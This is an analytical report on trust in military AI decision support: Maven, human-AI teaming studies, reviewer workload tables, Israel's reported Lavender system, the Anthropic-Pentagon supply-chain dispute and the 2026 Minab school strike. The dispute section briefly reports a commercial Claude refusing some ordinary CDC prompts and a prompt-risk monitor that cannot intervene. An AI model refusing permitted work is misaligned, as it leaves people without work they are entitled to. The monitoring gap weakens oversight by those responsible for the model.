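The training total may leave out courses run by units, and someone who uses GenAI.mil, a general office tool, to tidy up a memo needs little instruction. But one of the uses Stanley mentioned was real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a fluent wrong answer could do serious harm. His statement does not describe the length or content of the training, and it gives no training figure for Maven. At least half of Maven's users in September had joined since January, so they had well under a year's experience with it.

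One of the more ambitious plans is Ender's Foundry, a simulation the Pentagon is building with data from live exercises to improve how people and machines work together and to develop new tactics. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has argued that simulations and exercises will be the key to trust between operators and the uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Exercises with live systems have an advantage over classroom training because equipment breaks and links drop without being scripted.

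Career paths matter as well as training courses, given Hawley's complaint that the Army moved Patriot crews on too soon. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that a RAND Corporation study argues for treating AI as a readiness issue in those fields. The study proposes "stackable certificates", short qualifications that people add to over time. These would suit a technology that changes every few months, but would do less for operators who change jobs just as they have learned what their detectors get wrong.

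In September 2026, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's plans for AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with them. The same month, Barrett (2026) covered an expert's call for the service to build trust in AI in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, along with a warning about fast and reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight.

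Comfort is a questionable goal for training, however. Patriot's crews were comfortable with their system, and the pressure of a faster enemy had been the reason for teaching them to fire early. In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, Thompson (2021) argued that feelings and group norms can raise a user's trust even when the system has not become more trustworthy. An enthusiastic instructor could quickly raise trust in this way. Calibrated trust would be a better goal for the Air Force, and an exercise can test for it by changing the system's quality without telling anyone and seeing whether airmen's trust changes to match.

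### Learning from rare and slow feedback

Even a well-trained operator has to keep learning on the job, and war makes this difficult. Balis and O'Neill raise the shortage of lessons from real operations mainly as a problem for AI, but it affects people just as much. A doctor who removes a growth gets a laboratory report on it within days, whereas an operator who accepts the launcher finding may never hear whether it was correct, and the wreck may not show what was hit.

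The feedback she does get is also one-sided. Suppose she judges 200 findings in a month, accepting 150 and rejecting 50. She gets reliable feedback on only 15, all of which she accepted, because nobody sends a patrol to check a finding she has rejected. If 13 of the 15 were correct, she learns a little about her acceptances but nothing about any launchers she may have wrongly rejected. Headquarters could correct this by following up a few randomly chosen rejections each month.

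Balis and O'Neill want more experimentation in training and exercises, where the organisers know the right answers and can share them with participants the same day. But people on the operator's own side write the scenarios, and they can only include failures they have thought of. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises", which helps if the people who devise them don't also write the procedures. Trainers can also draw scenarios from test reports. The Army knew from its own trials that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and could have trained every crew on those cases before the war began.

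## Forming the team around the system

An operator who has trained on every known fault of the detector still depends on people she may never meet. She can confirm from the footage that the truck has something long on its back, but she has to rely on others to check that the clip shows the right warehouse, that the database entry is current, and that a strike would be lawful.

### What each person can vouch for

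At least seven kinds of specialist contribute to the finding about the truck, and some of them work for companies far from the headquarters.

| Role | What they can vouch for | What they have to take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | The video and records arrived complete and readable | Whether the records are true |
| Model developer | How the detector did on test pictures | Whether this district looks like those pictures |
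| Integrator | The product works with this unit's data and routines | How accurate the detector is here |
| Analyst | What the reports and images say about the warehouse | Which material the software filtered out |
| Operator | The label fits the footage on her screen | Whether the footage belongs to this place and time |
| Legal adviser | A strike would be lawful if the facts are as described | The facts |
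| Planner | The aircraft and weapon suit the target | Whether the target is what the label says |

The finding can be wrong even if all seven do their jobs well. Suppose the drone stamps its video in Greenwich time, while the unit's signals database uses local time, three hours ahead. A clip and an intercept both marked 09:00 were recorded three hours apart, and the radio may have belonged to a vehicle that left before the truck arrived. The data engineer has checked that every item has a time, the developer's test results are accurate, and the analyst sees two sources that seem to agree. The mistake is in the connection between the two systems, because nobody in the chain has checked that they use the same time zone.

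Integrators, who fit a product to a unit's existing data and ways of working, have the best chance of catching the problem. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht point out in *Integrators at War* (2025) that hardly anyone notices integrators while things go well. When something fails, people tend to blame a design fault or user error. Developers often know little about military work or the law on using force, and senior users often know little about the technology, so integrators have to understand both groups well enough to translate between them.

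Müller and colleagues give the Battle of Midway in 1942 as an example of poor integration, because nobody had taught the users of a Japanese code to vary their codewords. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had a false report of a water shortage there broadcast. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the guess. The code itself was also weak, since the Americans had already broken into it, but a test of the code alone would not have shown that its users were reusing codewords.

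Integrators can also see a problem but be unable to do much about it, because powerful users can overrule them or dismiss those who work as outside consultants. Müller and colleagues warn that this imbalance can keep integrators silent. They recommend mandatory training for integrators, minimum standards for their responsibilities, and organised discussions with users throughout a system's life. Their case rests on argument and history, and it concerns decisions to start a war, which are too rare for anyone to test whether the integration worked. A targeting cell can test this more easily because it handles enough findings to count how often times and places fail to match.

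In the early development of Maven, a contractor called ECS Federal did much of the integration work. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI companies that took part, and perhaps as many as 70. If 21 companies each had to agree on formats with all the others, they would need 210 agreements. With an integrator in the middle, they would need only 21, but they would then depend heavily on one firm that most of Maven's users have probably never heard of.

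### Trust borrowed from the makers

Most users cannot check all these connections themselves, so they often trust a system because they trust someone who built it or vouches for it. Balis and O'Neill found this transitive trust among users of British decision support tools.

In the parachute example, the French army restored confidence in a packing machine by making its supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute. The jump was almost worthless as a test of the machine. If one parachute in 500 had been badly packed, a single jump would have had a 0.2% chance of revealing it. The rule probably worked because the supervisor now shared the paratroopers' risk, and because the random choice stopped him from packing a parachute specially for himself.

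It is hard to make a detector's developers share the risk of its errors. They don't live beside the warehouse, and a wrong label may never be discovered, whereas a parachute's failure is obvious at once. Random selection is much easier to adopt. A supplier who chooses the footage for a demonstration can choose clear days, so a unit could instead draw 30 of the previous week's findings at random and have the supplier's engineer review them with the analysts.

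Maven's developers got close to their users through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the system. The exercises ran from simulations up to live fire against practice targets. Companies sent field engineers to the exercises and on deployments abroad to teach soldiers to use the system and note which features frustrated them. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it.

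This arrangement made the system more trustworthy as well as more trusted. One soldier at first said, in obscene terms, that AI for artillery didn't work, but Probasco reports that experience overcame such opinions. Soldiers stayed somewhat sceptical and switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop, and it is a good sign that they felt free to do this with the system's makers in the room. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who had built or championed the system, though Probasco's team also watched exercises. Familiarity can also discourage criticism, because an analyst who has shared a tent with an engineer for three months may find it harder to report that the latest release is worse.

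Borrowed trust fades as more people use a system, as Balis and O'Neill predicted. Maven is still spreading, and a Pentagon official quoted by Harper says it is also going to the National Guard Bureau. If one engineer can get to know 150 users, 100,000 users would need about 670 engineers. Most users will instead hear about the system from a colleague who heard about it from someone else. If each person who passes on a verdict of "good for this job" or "not good" reverses it one time in ten, the verdict is right about 76% of the time after three people and about 63% after six, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

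The verdict also goes out of date. A sergeant who praises the detector she used in the spring may be describing software that the developers have since replaced twice.

It also matters who vouches for a system. Balis and O'Neill note that the people who work on military AI now are advocates for it. Praise from someone who would praise almost any version is weak evidence that a particular version is good. They also describe a project at the telecoms company BT that introduced an AI-enabled decision support tool to help replace Britain's telephone network. The project worked best when the longest-serving engineers, who might have been expected to distrust AI, worked with the data specialists. A sceptic's approval is better evidence because she could easily have withheld it. Written error counts for each release are better still, since they don't change as people pass them on.

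### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps is also the main example of how much smaller a team can become. Its Maven cell of about 20 people matched the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that earlier cell as the most efficient in US military history.

The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. The Iraq cell fought a war, while the corps showed its performance largely through exercises. The 20 people also leave out the companies that wrote the algorithms, the contractor that integrated them and MORSE Corporation, which tested them continuously, so some of the work had moved outside the cell. Even so, these points can't fully explain a hundredfold difference, and much of the extra staff's work was probably slow copying between systems, which causes its own mistakes.

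The comparison covers efficiency but not how many wrong targets either cell caught. The smaller cell may have lost some checks along with the people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for US Army research organisations, describe several checks that army staffs use today. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates repeat the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission and what could go wrong. Military lawyers review the rules of engagement.

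These routines make people say things aloud. An analyst who has to brief a colleague on a launcher will probably mention that she saw it in a single hazy frame. If she just clicks "accept" and the software forwards the request, the next person may see only the label. Madison and colleagues cite the 2003 Battle of Nasiriyah, where units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and an American aircraft attacked US Marines by mistake. They also describe the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, where US forces killed 42 people after mistaking the hospital for a Taliban target. The Army already had rules of engagement and legal training by then, so such checks don't guarantee safety when people fail to follow them.

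A large staff also provides an unplanned check, because someone in it may happen to know something relevant about a target. Suppose one officer in a thousand knows that a certain barracks has become a clinic. The chance that at least one person knows is about 86% in a group of 2,000 and 2% in a group of 20. This comparison overstates the value of the large staff, since most of its members never see any given target. Before the 1999 embassy bombing, an officer with independent knowledge came across the target by chance, but his warning did not stop the strike.

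Adding people to a cell helps only if they know different things. Reviewers who all consult the same faulty database can all miss the same error. A force that wants a smaller cell should therefore check, for each post it plans to remove, whether the person has knowledge or contacts that the software doesn't replace. It could also run the same exercise with a large cell and a small one, plant the same 50 errors in both, and count how many each cell catches.

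Balis and O'Neill expect headquarters not to shrink as much as the technology would allow, because they will probably need spare staff to make up for the weaknesses of both AI and people. An enemy may destroy part of a headquarters or its network, and people have to sleep. If the 20 members of a cell had to cover three shifts, about seven would be on duty at a time. At 1,000 decisions an hour, that would cut the time for each decision from 72 seconds to 25.

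### Software as a member of the crew

The best-known experiments on software as a team member use a drone simulator. As Cooke describes it, three operators coordinate by headset or text chat to photograph targets on the ground. One flies the aircraft, one runs the camera and one plans the route.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews whose pilot was a computer program, a person new to the task, or an experienced experimenter. Crews with the program got about the same overall mission scores as crews with a novice pilot, but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot did best.

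The researchers also put unexpected obstacles in the crews' way. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that crews with the expert overcame the most, while crews with the program did about as well as ordinary human crews but were more rigid and reorganised themselves less. Later summaries describe the program less favourably. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research in several fields, reports that teams with an artificial member score significantly lower on coordinated awareness, and links this to the agent's failure to anticipate what others need. That fits the comparison with the expert's crews, but crews with the program overcame obstacles no less well than crews with a beginner.

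The program also predates modern language models, which converse far more easily, so its stiff communication is weak evidence about today's software. Newer systems may still fail to anticipate what their teammates need to know. A good pilot tells the camera operator about a speed restriction before she asks, but a detector that marks the warehouse won't flag that yesterday's briefing called the same building a clinic unless somebody has designed the system to compare the two.

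People also treat a crew member differently when they think it is a machine. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an experiment in which the third crew member was always human, but some crews were told it was a person working remotely and others that it was a synthetic agent. In preliminary observations, crews ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it tersely. If analysts do the same with a real system, they may never give it the context it needs, such as what they already know about a site.

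Crews in these experiments work together only for hours, and most of the wider evidence has the same limit. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, cite a review of 76 studies that found most took place in laboratories. The newer *Robots in the moral loop* followed 62 military cadets for three months, long enough for habits to form. It randomly assigned them to a human or robot adviser, both of which gave the same kinds of help, including target validation and threat analysis. However, the cadets were students in a course, and the study focused on ethical advice.

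### When people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall appeared mainly in tasks that required a decision, while there were signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something.

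In experiments, people and AI working together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse. AI has improved since most of those experiments, so it probably now outperforms people on more tasks.

This is an average over experiments in which a person and an AI mostly judged the same material, so it doesn't cover reviewers who gather new evidence. Armed forces also have legal and moral reasons to keep people involved, which accuracy scores don't measure. But the finding is evidence against assuming that a human reviewer will always improve a good detector's results.

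A team can do better by dividing the cases between the detector and the analyst. Suppose the detector is again right 90% of the time on clear days and 40% in haze, and the analyst is right about 70% of the time in both. If one day in five is hazy, the detector alone is right 80% of the time. If the team uses the detector on clear days and the analyst on hazy ones, it is right 86% of the time, and nobody has to judge which individual labels to overrule. The soldiers who switched off algorithms in bad conditions were following this kind of rule. It requires someone who knows when the detector gets worse and has permission to turn it off.

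### Teammate, tool or working dog

Many researchers want people to think of such systems as teammates. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) argue that as agents take over tasks once given to people, researchers should study how the two can work together effectively and spend less time on how many agents one person can manage. The US National Academies' 2021 report for the Air Force also treated people and AI as a team, because each depends on the other's work, but said that people should keep authority.

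The word "team" fits some systems better than others. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes an Air Force system called IMPACT, in which an operator chooses a "play" for several uncrewed vehicles and software agents work out the details. If she changes part of the play, the agents reassign the vehicles to keep to her intent. She and the agents have to coordinate continually, much as colleagues do. The word fits less well for a detector that labels trucks in one picture after another, because it doesn't coordinate with the operator in this way.

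Critics think the word "teammate" misleads even where it seems to fit. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control, and that the idea of a teammate leads designers to imitate people instead. Joanna Bryson, who rejected the notion of trusting AI, and two colleagues argued in 2023 that people don't collaborate with the machines they design. A human teammate can be ashamed of a mistake or refuse an order, and is accountable for what she does. Officers who think of software as a teammate may expect some of this from it.

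The teammate idea can also be used to raise trust that the system hasn't earned. Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, suggest that people trust machines less than human colleagues partly because they blame machines more readily for errors and miss the social side of teamwork. One remedy they propose is to make algorithms seem more human, based on a literature review that found only three suitable studies and comments from eight people. Even if this worked, it would make the detector more likeable without improving its performance in haze.

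In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes a different approach to opaque AI systems: people should handle them as they handle military working dogs. A dog's handler can't see into its mind, and the dog may act against her wishes. She can still rely on it because she knows from long experience what it does well and what unsettles it. She also decides when to let it off the leash, and answers for the result. Wood thinks familiarity matters more than transparency for handling AI this way.

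Handlers would take part from the start. They would watch the system being trained, learn what data it had seen, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether conditions suited it, and could halt a strike. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. Most users are considerably less involved now. With this experience, handlers could apply the haze rule with some confidence.

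Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A dog's mistake affects one patrol, while a fault in networked software can appear everywhere at once, and an enemy can poison the data. Attachment is another risk. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. The proposal also keeps the teammate idea. Wood says handlers should view the system as a collaborator whether or not it really is one, so the proposal remains open to much of the critics' complaint.

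A dog handler can see the street for herself, but an operator using decision support software sees it largely through the software she is supposed to be watching, so she may have no other sign that it is behaving oddly. A detector can also change with every update, whereas a dog stays the same animal for years. Wood relies partly on handlers' "gut feelings", which deserve much less confidence when feedback is rare, as it is for labels.

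The proposal is a philosophical argument, and nobody seems to have tested it in a headquarters. It also can't apply to every user, since 100,000 people can't all attend the training of each model. A unit could instead appoint one or two handlers for each important function, such as vehicle detection. They would test every new release on local footage before others used it, log its errors by weather and terrain, and have authority to switch it off. With one handler for every 50 users, Maven would need about 2,000 handlers. The log would be as important as the handler's instinct, because a replacement could read it.

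## What commanders, suppliers and allies take on trust

A handler can switch off a detector only if a commander has given her the authority. The same commander decides how many targets he wants and how soon. He is responsible for what his headquarters does with them, and he is further from the footage than almost anyone else in the chain.

In the usual order of work outlined by Defense One, the commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist then matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. By the time the commander sees the truck on a slide, its label may have come from a detector, the choice of weapon from a ranking and the summary from a language model.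 A slide marked "launcher, high confidence" looks the same whoever or whatever produced it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such systems have attracted little policy scrutiny because people assume they preserve human judgement.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Amir Husain, co-author of a book on AI in combat, told Fortune that the laws of armed conflict hold a person accountable whatever the level of automation (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*).

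The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than that. It makes a commander liable for war crimes by people under his control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about a truck is generally not a war crime, so the doctrine may not apply to it. In the ordinary military sense of responsibility, however, a commander also answers for the arrangements he made, such as how many people check findings and how long they get. He made those decisions himself, but he may have had no way to check the label.

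### What an order leaves time for

Suppose a cell has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and half of the findings they review are good enough to pass on. To check a finding properly, a reviewer consults a second sensor, looks at the date of the record and makes a phone call, which takes 20 minutes in total. The number of targets the commander orders then determines how many findings the reviewers can check properly.

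| Targets ordered per day | Findings to review | Average time for each | Share that could get a proper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 24 minutes | All |
| 200 | 400 | 12 minutes | 60% |
| 400 | 800 | 6 minutes | 30% |
| 800 | 1,600 | 3 minutes | 15% |

Reviewers who are ordered to produce 400 targets can meet the order more easily by rejecting fewer findings. If they accept everything, they need to review only 400 findings, which halves their workload. An order for volume therefore encourages acceptance, even if the commander also tells staff to be careful.

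Adding reviewers would restore the 20 minutes, but it wouldn't get a patrol's report in before a ten-minute deadline if the patrol needs an hour to reach the building. Tight deadlines rule out the slowest sources first, and these are often the ones that don't depend on the software.

An acceptable error rate limits the share of targets that are wrong, but not how many. A tolerance of 10% allows 10 wrong targets a day if the commander orders 100, and 80 if he orders 800. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, told Fortune that AI multiplies errors by orders of magnitude. He offered no measurement, but part of his claim is simple arithmetic, since at a constant error rate, ten times as many strikes produce ten times as many wrong ones. A commander who wants to limit harm has to set a maximum number of errors as well as an acceptable rate.

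### Lavender

The best-known account of an army accepting such terms concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

The sources said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% had links to these groups. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists of junior militants without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, since these groups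 have no women fighters. The sources also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have checked the whole list in about five working weeks. The check, as described, could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. The 10% figure is also less reliable than it sounds, because the sources said that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a militant, which included police and civil defence workers, and that superiors kept pressing for more targets. An error rate measured under one definition is a poor guide to the rate under a looser one. The figure also excludes strikes on the right person's house after he had left, which the sources described too.

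The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting has supported parts of the officers' account. A week after the article, the Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool used to look for people who resembled known militants. He said the army had used it in the 2021 fighting and that people made the decisions. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the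 Hamas attack that day and said it had acted lawfully.

The lecture makes the broadest reading of the denial hard to believe, and the order closely matches what the officers said about civilian deaths. But neither the 10% error rate nor the 20-second reviews appear to have been independently confirmed. Whether Lavender counts as AI or a database matters less than what an officer had to do before approving a name. The army could settle that by releasing its review times and the share of names that officers rejected.

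### Flatter headquarters and slower layers

Balis and O'Neill think simply speeding up today's headquarters won't work. They compare a headquarters to a car designed for 70 miles an hour. An engineer may be able to tune it to reach 100, but neither the car nor the driver can keep that up. Companies have found that AI works better in flat organisations, where people share information sideways, than in hierarchies where each layer checks and authorises data before releasing it. Balis and O'Neill expect military headquarters to become smaller and flatter too, and want forces to experiment with replacing the traditional staff branches, which separate functions such as intelligence, operations and plans.

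Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters once organised itself around four functions (understand, design, operate and enable) but went back to the traditional branches. A 2021 exercise with AI decision support tools then exposed weaknesses in those branches. In another test, on a deployment, a British armoured infantry brigade did parts of its planning in a tenth of the time. Balis and O'Neill give no matching figure for the quality of the plans.

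Balis and O'Neill also want to change how armies produce commanders. They suggest moving people less often and perhaps managing a senior headquarters team as a unit, because frequent moves leave teams little time to build trust. They report anecdotally that the British Army often steers numerate officers towards procurement, and that majors chosen for staff college are frequently in the lowest quarter for numeracy. This prepares officers poorly for command, where they have to know what a confidence of 80% means. A smaller headquarters also has fewer posts in which future commanders can learn, and Balis and O'Neill want armies to keep enough of them.

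The case for keeping slower layers is that each one gives somebody a chance to stop a mistake. Balis and O'Neill partly accept this, since they want forces to keep structures that can work without AI. They also tell the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. He waited instead of reporting the launch, because the warning didn't feel right. They use the story to show the value of intuition, but it supports slow layers just as well, because Petrov's intuition would have made no difference if the system had sent its alarm straight to the top. Defense One argues that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, targeting moved faster than people could validate its steps.

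Slow review alone does not prevent mistakes, though, as the three review meetings before the Belgrade embassy bombing showed. A layer of review is worth keeping if it adds new information or allows time for some to arrive. The risk of waiting also depends on the target, since the truck may drive away within the hour but the warehouse will still be there tomorrow. A headquarters could therefore move quickly on vehicles and keep a slower review for buildings, where an old record is most likely to mislead.

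NATO has met resistance to Maven in its middle ranks. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (November 2026), Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the alliance's rollout, said that admirals and generals understand the need for such tools. He said the problem is his own peers, the "frozen middle", who would rather stick with PowerPoint, and he called their thinking understandable but dangerous. His account places the resistance lower in the ranks than Balis and O'Neill did when they expected that it might come from people in positions of power.

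David's job is to spread the system, and he gave no figures on who resists it or why. He has a point about PowerPoint, because a slide usually has no link back to the evidence. But colonels also run the branches where staff find bad records, and some of them may have good reasons for their reluctance. NATO could find out by asking reluctant officers which finding they last refused to use and what was wrong with it.

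### What a supplier can see and change

Commanders also depend on companies outside their chain of command. A lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Pentagon has produced the best public description of what each side can see. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses it. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic's limits on use exist only in the contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing them.

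The military's knowledge of the model is also limited. It can test a model's answers but can't trace why the model gave them, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Anthropic says it has no back door or remote "kill switch". But it shapes each new version through training, so the Pentagon can either keep an old version that falls behind or accept a new one that it has to test again. Some changes would be obvious. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US public health agency CDC until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. It would be much harder to notice if a new version gave slightly less weight to old records in its summaries.

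Suppliers can also leave. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its employees objected, and Palantir took over the work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk.

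Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a company should not decide which lawful operations its software may support. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael cited the company's power to alter the model. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.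 Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a government lawyer on the "very real prospect of new red lines". AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on it.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court set aside one designation. It found that the government had backed away from its claim about a back door, leaving a lack of "trust" as its remaining justification, and had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two to one, under a broader law. The majority held that the risk depends on what Anthropic does to the model, not on its motives. The dissenting judge thought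 the law covered deceptive sabotage but not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

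Trust in Anthropic as a supplier failed, but the dispute was not about whether Claude worked. Hegseth told the company that the model had "exquisite capabilities", and the military continued to rely on it for a while. Angelo cites a report that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days to remove the model, presumably because nobody could replace it immediately.

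A military has good reason to worry about depending on a company that can change its model, and it is free to prefer a supplier that sets no limits. But every supplier retrains its models, so excluding one company doesn't remove the dependence. A military could reduce it with advance notice of changes, the right to keep running a version its staff have tested, and a second supplier whose model they have also tested. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have stopped an analyst from using Claude to summarise reports about the truck for a commander's decision.

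### Relying on an ally's findings

All 32 NATO members have access to the alliance's version of Maven. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, examines four coalition uses of such systems: building a shared picture of the battlefield, supporting targeting, speeding up decisions about which secrets to share, and translating. Staff have had to track national caveats, the limits each country puts on its own forces, in "enormous spreadsheets". CSET finds that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. NATO Maven got its first security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. Security accreditation concerns how well a system protects information, so an accredited system can still misidentify a tanker as a launcher.

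Suppose a Norwegian officer receives the launcher finding from an American system. She may not know which sensor filmed the truck or how much evidence the detector needed, and secrecy rules may stop her American colleague from telling her. Norway could still test the system without seeing inside it, by sending it 200 pictures whose contents are already known and counting the mistakes. The Americans could also attach the date of the last observation to each finding without naming the sensor. These checks would work for labels on vehicles, but not for a judgement about what the enemy intends.

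She also has to separate the facts from the rules. Norway can accept the label "launcher" if the detector has tested well, because it is a factual claim about the truck. "Approved target" also includes an American judgement about how much harm to civilians is acceptable, which Norway has to make for itself. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks whose threshold applies when allies with different rules share an autonomous system, and proposes that each state declare its own in machine-readable form. The idea would also suit decision support, where software could mark findings that fall outside the rules of the officer reading them.

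Allies that use American AI also have to trust that they will keep access to it. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 later returned, but GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Washington had shown it could cut off access instantly. According to CSET, the US action against Anthropic has added to allies' doubts about American suppliers, and several governments now want "sovereign AI". ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States. That will be expensive, and the Pentagon's AI chief said in September that allies lack the resources to keep pace (The Next Web, *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace*,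 2026).

Separate national systems would make it harder to share findings. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* reports a warning that commanders could receive contradictory results from different countries' models, with no clear basis for choosing between them. But contradictions can be useful. Suppose two countries' models each classify 85% of vehicles correctly as launchers or non-launchers, and their errors are independent. The models disagree about one vehicle in four, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. If both countries use the same model, their results always agree and are right 85% of the time. Real models share many errors, so the gain from using different models would be smaller, but the disagreements would still show officers which vehicles to look at again.

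## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US databases still listed the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The strike is the deadliest known mistake of a campaign that relied on Maven, but the extent of Maven's role in it is disputed.

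The US government has said little officially about the strike, and the Pentagon has published no findings. Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. President Trump has said that "it is possible" that old intelligence or a mistake led to the strike. Nearly everything else about the decision comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of it is available only in one outlet's summary of another's story. The evidence about the site is much better because it includes satellite images, video and missile fragments.

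### How a base building became a school

The school stands on a block that also contains Revolutionary Guard naval buildings, which were lawful targets. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates the school building's separation from the base to the period between 2013 and 2016. In those years a fence went up, watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. The school also gained a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identifies a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website or other online presence for years.

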